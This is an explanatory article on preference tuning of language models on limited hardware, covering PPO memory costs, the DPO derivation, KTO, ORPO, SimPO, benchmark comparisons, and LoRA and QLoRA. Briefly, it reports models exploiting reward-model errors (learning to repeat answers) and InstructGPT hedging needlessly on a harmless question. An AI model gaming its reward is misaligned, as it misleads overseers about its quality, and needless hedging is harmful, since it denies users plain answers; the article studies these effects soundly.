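# Low-compute preference tuning: why alignment methods that run on one workstation spread, and what they cost in quality and robustness

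## What is preference tuning, and why does it take so much memory?

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of a language model. People, or another model in their place, compare answers to the same question, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Together with earlier stages, it turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The standard method once required a server with several data-centre graphics cards. Since 2023, simpler training losses, small trainable add-ons and compressed weights have made preference tuning possible on one gaming card, and open-source and academic groups quickly adopted it.

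### Weights, pretraining and preference pairs

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. An "8B" model has 8 billion weights. The procedure produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

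Pretraining sets a model's weights by running it over a very large body of text. After each batch, software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. That direction, together with its size, is the weight's gradient. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, a trick question about why one should eat socks after meditating. The output continued in the style of a web page of questions and answers.

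Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective. This works, but somebody has to write every answer, and a written example doesn't show which of two fluent answers is worse.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For a request to explain autumn leaves to a six-year-old, a labeller might prefer two plain sentences over a correct paragraph on chlorophyll. Preference tuning rests on the assumption that classifying answers is easier than generating them, as Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) spell out in *Efficient RLHF*.

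### The classic recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a model. Earlier researchers had used it for summarisation and text style. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models to follow general instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their method has three steps.

**Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts gave a first instruction-following model.

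**A reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is a language model whose last layer the team replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. Its loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the difference between two scores becomes a predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Only differences count, so the scores have no natural zero.

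When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some labellers and tested them on others, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so there was not much room to do better. But a reward model also passes on its labellers' habits. InstructGPT tended to hedge, and answered, for example, that there is no accurate way to predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

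**Reinforcement learning.** The third step trains the policy, the usual name here for the language model under training, to produce answers that score well. The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the quantity it maximises for each answer is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model from step one. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. With InstructGPT's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, an answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses about 0.14 points.

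The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a fitted estimate of human preferences, and optimisation exploits its errors. The penalty is not always enough. Santacroce and colleagues used the same $\beta$ on questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that their models often learned to repeat their answers.

PPO also needs a fourth model, called a value model or critic. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so its score doesn't show how much each of the several hundred tokens contributed. The value model estimates, at each token, the reward still to come. The update makes tokens more likely if the outcome is better than the estimate and less likely if it is worse. PPO also clips these updates. In InstructGPT's settings, once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the policy generated it, moving it further no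 longer improves the training objective.

In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, and the value model supplies its estimates. Training then updates both the policy and the value model. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers in batches of 512, or 500 rounds. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up this process, still describes the same four models and hundreds of rounds.

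The recipe became famous because of its results. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The tuning also took little computation by the standards of the field. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3 (one such unit is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), 4.9 for the supervised stage and 60 for the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning therefore used under 2% as much computation as pretraining, even with the extra updates on pretraining text that the team added because PPO alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

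For somebody with one graphics card, memory is a harder limit than computing power, because running out of memory stops the run with an error, while too little computing power only makes it take longer.

### Sixteen bytes per weight

A graphics card works at full speed only on numbers in its own memory, the VRAM. While a model trains, that memory holds several numbers for every weight. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the standard count. It assumes mixed-precision training, in which the heavy arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the updates use 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). It also assumes Adam, the most common optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Each weight then needs:

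- 2 bytes for the weight itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits;
- 4 bytes for a running average of its gradients;
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares, by which Adam scales the step.

That makes 16 bytes per weight, only 2 of which store the weight itself. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave the example of GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB but need 24 GB to train, not counting working memory. The same count applies to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with Adam, 16-bit weights and 32-bit copies. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it.

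A frozen model needs far less memory than one being trained. The reward and reference models only run forwards, so the card has to store just their weights (*HybridFlow*, 2024), which take 2 bytes each at 16 bits.

For a policy with 8 billion weights, and three companions of the same size, the bill looks like this:

| Model | Role in PPO | Bytes per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 128 GB |
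| Value model | trained | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 16 GB |
| Total | | 36 | 288 GB |

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model needs only the memory in the first row, so by this count PPO needs 2.25 times as much. Santacroce and colleagues put the ratio at more than three.

In practice, the models are not always the same size. OpenAI used a reward model and a value model of 6 billion weights each for every InstructGPT policy, even the one with 175 billion, partly because larger reward models trained unstably and partly to save computation. *HybridFlow* mentions a 7-billion-weight policy with a larger value model and reward model, of 70 billion weights each, which would need almost 1,400 GB by the same arithmetic.

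This account matches practice reasonably well. Santacroce and colleagues could not fit full PPO for the 7-billion-weight Llama on their eight 80 GB A100 cards, so they scaled up from a smaller model and estimated that it would need 220 GB on each card, about 112 GB of it for the models. Their software divided the optimizer's 12 bytes per weight among the eight cards and kept everything else on each one. A trained model therefore takes 5.5 bytes per weight on each card and a frozen one takes 2, so the four models, two trained and two frozen, take 15 bytes per weight, or 105 GB.

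Most of the remainder in that estimate, about 101 GB, is activations, the intermediate results of the forward run that the card keeps until it has computed the gradients. They grow with the number and length of the texts in a batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues give a figure of 60 GB for GPT-2 with a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each. Checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when needed, cuts this to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. A real run therefore needs at least 288 GB, and how much more depends on the settings.

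The value model adds training time as well as memory use. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a typical PPO round took 582 seconds on a server with eight A100 cards. Updating the value model took 151 seconds, nearly as long as the 160 seconds for the policy. Freezing the value model shortened the round to 421 seconds and lowered peak memory by 9.4 GB per card, but producing a value model good enough to freeze had first taken about 900 GPU-hours of ordinary PPO.

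### What a consumer card can hold

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Technical Deep Dive*, from January 2025, lists consumer graphics cards with 12 GB of memory (the RTX 5070, at a launch price of $550), 16 GB (the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080) and 32 GB (the RTX 5090, at $2,000). The RTX 5090 can run an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits with memory left over. Training that model with full PPO would take 288 GB before counting activations, which would fill nine of these cards. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists the card as not supporting NVLink, the company's fast connection between cards. At 36 bytes per weight, full PPO fills a single 32 GB card at about 0.9 billion weights.

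Engineers have long been able to move some of this memory load off a single card. ZeRO, built by Rajbhandari and colleagues, splits the optimizer's numbers, the gradients and finally the weights across many cards. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes how to move much of the load to the computer's ordinary memory, and reports training models ten times larger on one card. Both methods still need 16 bytes in total per trained weight, so they require either more cards or enough ordinary memory.

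Shrinking the total means cutting one of the quantities that go into it, and there are three to cut.

One factor is the number of models held in memory. The online RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists lower memory use, and therefore fewer graphics cards, as one advantage of reinforcement learning methods that don't use a value model. In the example above, dropping the value model saves 128 GB. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs, uses neither a value model nor a reward model, so it needs 144 GB in the same example.

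Memory use also depends on the number of trained weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter, so nearly every weight takes 2 bytes instead of 16. With the adapter switched off, the policy is the reference model again, so a second copy is unnecessary. Santacroce and colleagues took this sharing furthest within PPO. Four separate models with LoRA took 53 GB per card, and sharing one base model across all four roles reduced this to 16 GB. Quality did not suffer on the 7-billion-weight Llama, where GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the shared version an expected win rate of 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for the separate version. On a model of 1.3 billion weights, the separate version did better. When the policy and the value model also shared an adapter, the Llama result dropped to 46.5%, below plain supervised fine-tuning.

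The last is the number of bits per weight. A frozen model does not need 16-bit precision to be useful. QLoRA stores the frozen model in 4-bit form and trains an adapter on top of it, which cuts the memory for 8 billion frozen weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB.

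## How do DPO and its successors do without a reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method by solving the RLHF objective analytically. The solution links each reward function to one optimal policy, so the policy can replace the reward model in the loss normally used to train the reward model.

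### From a reward to a policy

The derivation starts from the same objective as the classic recipe. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the drift penalty, written as a KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

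This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. This normalizer is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

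Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, their rewards are 0 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multipliers are $e^0 = 1$ for A and $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for B. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.80 and 1.48, which sum to $Z = 2.28$. Dividing each product by $Z$, the best policy gives A 35% and B 65%.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. PPO avoids the problem by improving the policy a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the equation and solved it for the reward:

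$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For answer B in the example, this gives $0.1 \log(0.65/0.20) + 0.1 \log 2.28$, or 0.12 + 0.08, which is the original reward of 0.2. Substituting the equation into the objective also shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The result is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where the first term does not depend on the policy and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

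### How the normalizer cancels

The loss used to train the reward model in RLHF already assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. This model gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the policy under training in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and taking the negative logarithm as before, gives the DPO loss:

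$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the log-ratio therefore acts as an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this form does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Any reward function can be written this way after adding a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

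The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the exact minimum. Real datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair, so the same answer always wins, and widening the margin lowers the loss however wide it already is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes DPO as prone to overfitting in this situation. A variant called IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, which is smallest when the difference between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

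### One pair, worked through

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the pair is partway through training. The log-probability of a whole answer is a large negative number because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of many tokens.

| | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −54 | −55 | −1 | −0.1 |

The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3, which gives a predicted 57% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. The loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

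The gradient shows what the next update does. With $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A gradient descent step on this loss pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this push. It is 0.43 for the pair above, 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, which the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of +3. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

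The margin depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it would still be 0.3 if the preferred answer lost 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one lost 5. DPO can also struggle when the answers are very similar. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on a dataset of right and wrong software calls that often differed in a single parameter value, and attributes the failure to this gradient. The two terms in the brackets are identical, and so cancel, up to the first token that differs.

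The setting $\beta$ controls how far the policy has to move from the reference model to satisfy the loss, and a higher value keeps the policy closer. For example, a predicted preference of 90% needs a margin of 2.2, which takes a difference of 22 between the log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. The tutorial *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO* (2025) gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

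### What DPO saves

DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model in memory. It replaces the reward model's score with the log-ratio of the probabilities these two models assign to an answer, and it needs no value model because it computes its loss on whole answers.

Even the reference model can be removed from GPU memory before training starts. The answers are fixed and the model is frozen, so the probabilities it assigns them never change. Software can run it over the dataset once, store two numbers per pair and unload it. For 60,000 pairs, those numbers take up about half a megabyte. In the example of a fully trained model with 8 billion weights, this lowers memory use from 144 GB to 128 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning, not counting activations. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) mentions this arrangement in a footnote but adds that it was not standard practice.

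DPO also generates no text during training. It computes the probabilities of answers written beforehand, which takes one forward pass per answer. In the original procedure, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. When reusing a public dataset written by other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers so that it fits the data better.

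The tutorial shows how small such a project can be. It used a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights to write four solutions to each problem in a sample of school maths questions, and a script checked the final answers. This produced about 1,900 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. Three passes of DPO over these pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, by 5% to 59%. The configuration, which trains an adapter on a 4-bit model, needs about 24 GB of memory.

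DPO also did well against PPO in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion weights. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. These results made DPO attractive, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

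### KTO: single answers instead of pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels for single answers. These are much easier to collect than side-by-side comparisons, which few people make outside research projects. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea for the method from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

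Write $\rho$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ of a single answer. The KTO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{for a desirable answer} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] & \text{for an undesirable answer} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ replaces the rejected answer that DPO would use for comparison. It is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is roughly how far the policy has drifted overall. Software estimates it with little compute by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios, and sets any negative result to zero. If $z_0$ is 1 and both weights $\lambda$ are 1, the two answers from the worked example have losses of 0.475 and 0.450. A policy that raised the probability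 of every answer would also raise $z_0$, so it would gain nothing on desirable answers.

KTO doesn't need preference pairs, but it keeps the reference model. It assumes that an answer can be labelled good or bad on its own. To convert existing preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every preferred answer good and every rejected one bad, an assumption they called naive. The weights $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones compensate for uneven data. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, they recommend setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$.

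The shape of the loss also affects how much labelling errors influence training. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, including those with the wrong label. KTO's gradient fades for answers at either extreme, so a badly mislabelled example has little effect, but a difficult and important one can have little effect too. The two losses also differ when labellers disagree. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the optimal DPO policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still makes B more likely than A when the reference model made B more than about 58 times as likely. KTO with equal weights raises A's probability relative to B's. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for noisy or contradictory feedback and expect DPO to work better on clean preference pairs.

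*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, even though it learned from less informative labels. On Llama models without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO, while on Pythia models there was no significant difference. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO even with 90% of the good answers discarded.

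### ORPO: one stage instead of two

DPO normally starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran this stage on a small model using only preferred answers and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose as well. The usual fine-tuning loss rewards the right tokens but does not explicitly penalize bad answers, and the two answers in a pair have a lot in common.

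Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds the missing penalty, so that one stage does both jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the typical probability of a token in the answer, found by exponentiating the average log-probability per token. Suppose the preferred answer in the worked pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 22. If their average log-probabilities under the policy are −2.0 and −2.5 per token, their odds are 0.157 and 0.089, and the preference term is 0.452. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for the 7-billion-weight Mistral model, this term adds only 0.045 to a fine-tuning loss of 2.0, so most of the training signal comes from imitating the preferred answer.

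ORPO removes the separate fine-tuning stage and the reference model, but it relies on the preferred answers being good enough to copy, not just better than the rejected ones. It also has no term that measures drift from the starting model.

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a strong baseline model. Llama-2 with ORPO won 9.4% of comparisons, against 5.0% for Meta's own chat version of the same size. Mistral with ORPO won 11.3%, or 12.2% with cleaner data, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO. The standard errors were about 1 point, so the lead over Zephyr could be due to chance. The team also tried to compare ORPO with DPO more directly on Llama-2, but the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO produced outputs too poor to evaluate, which suggests a problem with that run more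 than a weakness of DPO.

### SimPO: an average score and a target margin

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also works without a reference model, but keeps supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage. Meng and colleagues started from a mismatch in DPO, whose implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model even though the finished model writes answers using only its own probabilities. In their DPO runs, the model gave the preferred answer a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

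SimPO uses that average as the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the preferred answer should lead. The recommended settings are a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred answer in the example scores −4 and the rejected one −5. The lead of 1 only just meets the target, so the loss is still 0.693.

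Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Without the division, the model has to inflate the probability of long texts whenever the longer answer is preferred. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive. Setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%, and too large a margin also hurt quality.

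SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point, because its loss has no term that does this. Meng and colleagues measured little drift, but acknowledged that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a competing loss, warns that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible.

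On a server with eight H100 cards, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. On a workstation the memory advantage mostly disappears, because DPO can also avoid keeping a separate reference model in memory. When DPO trains an adapter, switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. In full fine-tuning, the reference scores can be computed in advance.

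### Do the successors beat DPO?

Meng and colleagues compared all of these losses on the same data, tuning the settings of each. The table gives the resulting percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. "Base" models had supervised fine-tuning on open data, and "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions.

| Training | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
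|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

The SimPO paper ranked its own method first, but that gave no reason to favor any of the other three. Among those, DPO beat KTO and ORPO in all four columns. ORPO also worked better from a fine-tuned model than from a raw one, which weakens the case for merging the stages. ORPO did poorly in the KTO paper's run too, where it lowered a fine-tuned model's GSM8K score from 39.0% to 36.5%.

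SimPO's lead did not hold in a test by other researchers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on answers from weak models, applied both losses to the same 8-billion-weight model and tried several SimPO settings close to the recommended ones. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, SimPO scored 62.4 and DPO 63.4, both well above the starting model. The paper notes that an earlier comparison also found SimPO slightly behind.

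*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, is the broadest comparison so far. Li trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems with DPO and 19 variants of it, five runs each, and tested the results on GSM8K. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, averaging 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. KTO, at 50.5%, and ORPO, at 53.9%, were not significantly better than DPO.

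The SimPO result probably reflects poorly chosen hyperparameters. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at least 2. With Li's values, the average token in the preferred answer must be about 148 times as likely as the average token in the rejected one to meet the target margin. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it need only be 1.6 times as likely.

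The finding that no variant wins is also weaker than it sounds. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, so the test could easily miss smaller real gains. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical loss values in all five runs because a software bug kept the data in the same order. For those methods, the five runs were not independent tests.

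Model size mattered more than the choice of loss and also changed the ranking. Among 7-billion-weight models trained with LoRA, SimPO moved from last place to first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, KTO with 80.2% and plain supervised fine-tuning with 76.4%. Much of this spread came from formatting, because these scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. With more flexible scoring, SimPO drops 4.9 points to about 81%, and supervised fine-tuning rises 3.9 points to about 80%. On benchmarks outside the training task, the 1.5-billion-weight models trained with different losses scored within about half a point of each other.

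Small reported gains also call for caution because they may come from extra tuning. *SynPO* (2025) counts one method-specific setting for DPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that KTO and SimPO benefit in comparisons from their extra settings. Each additional setting also requires more trial runs, which someone with a single graphics card has to do one after another.

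## How do LoRA and QLoRA fit the training into one graphics card?

Even with DPO, full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights takes at least 128 GB of memory. LoRA reduces this to about 17 GB. QLoRA needs roughly 10 GB, including working memory.

### A small correction beside each matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its intermediate results. Full fine-tuning changes every number in every grid. Edward Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, left each matrix $W$ as it was and added a correction made from two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

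$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $N$ columns, and $B$ has $N$ rows and $r$ columns. Their product has the same dimensions as $W$, but training sets only $2Nr$ numbers. With $N = 4{,}096$ and a rank $r$ of 16, $W$ holds 16.8 million weights and the two thin matrices together hold 131,000, or 0.8% of that. But $A$ reduces each input to 16 numbers before $B$ expands them again, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the input. Whether such an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning depends mainly on how much there is to learn.

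Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. The first update changes only $B$, because the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor and is therefore zero.

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, used $\alpha = 32$, which multiplies the correction by 2 at rank 16 and by 0.125 at rank 256. Dividing by $r$ keeps the best learning rate almost constant. It changed by a factor of less than 2 between ranks 4 and 512, so changing the rank doesn't require a new search for the learning rate. LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a rate copied from a full fine-tuning recipe would be far too low.

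For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter weights at rank 256 with adapters on all the large matrices. The number of adapter weights is proportional to the rank, so rank 16 gives about 44 million, or 0.5% of the model. Each adapter weight takes 16 bytes including its gradient and optimizer values, for a total of 0.7 GB. The frozen weights take 16 GB at 16 bits each, which brings the total to 16.7 GB before activations. The finished adapter takes about 88 MB on disk. Users can load it beside the original model or add its correction to $W$ once, after which the model runs at its original speed.

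### Why computation falls by only a third

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For each token, the forward pass through an $N$ by $N$ matrix takes $N^2$ multiply-adds. The backward pass takes another $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the weights and $N^2$ more to send the gradient to the previous layer. Full fine-tuning therefore takes $3N^2$ in total.

Freezing $W$ removes only the gradient of the weights. Earlier layers have adapters too, so the backward run still has to go through $W$ to reach them. The two thin matrices add $2Nr$ multiply-adds to the forward run and $4Nr$ to the backward run:

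$$2N^2 + 6Nr \quad \text{instead of} \quad 3N^2$$

With $N = 4{,}096$, LoRA needs 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, also gives the 67% figure. Checkpointing, which repeats the forward run to save memory, adds $N^2$ to the computation for both methods and raises the rank-16 share to about 75%.

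A single LoRA run may also leave much of a fast card idle. In *PLoRA*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an A100 while it trained one adapter on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Only about 16.7% of the card's slots for parallel work were occupied, at every batch size from 1 to 16 and every rank from 8 to 128. The card clearly had room for more work, though not necessarily the other 83% of its speed. Yan and colleagues trained up to 32 adapters at once on one shared frozen model, which raised throughput by as much as 12.8 times. This helps anyone who has to try several learning rates or values of $\beta$, since those trials can run at the same time. A gaming card has less spare memory, so it would hold fewer adapters.

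### QLoRA: sixteen values for every weight

Tim Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA in 2023 and used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB card. At 16 bits, that model's weights alone take 130 GB.

QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, so evenly spaced values would leave the outer ones almost unused. The 4-bit NormalFloat format spaces its values to match the curve, so that each represents about the same number of weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring values near zero are less than 0.1 apart, while the two largest are 0.72 and 1.

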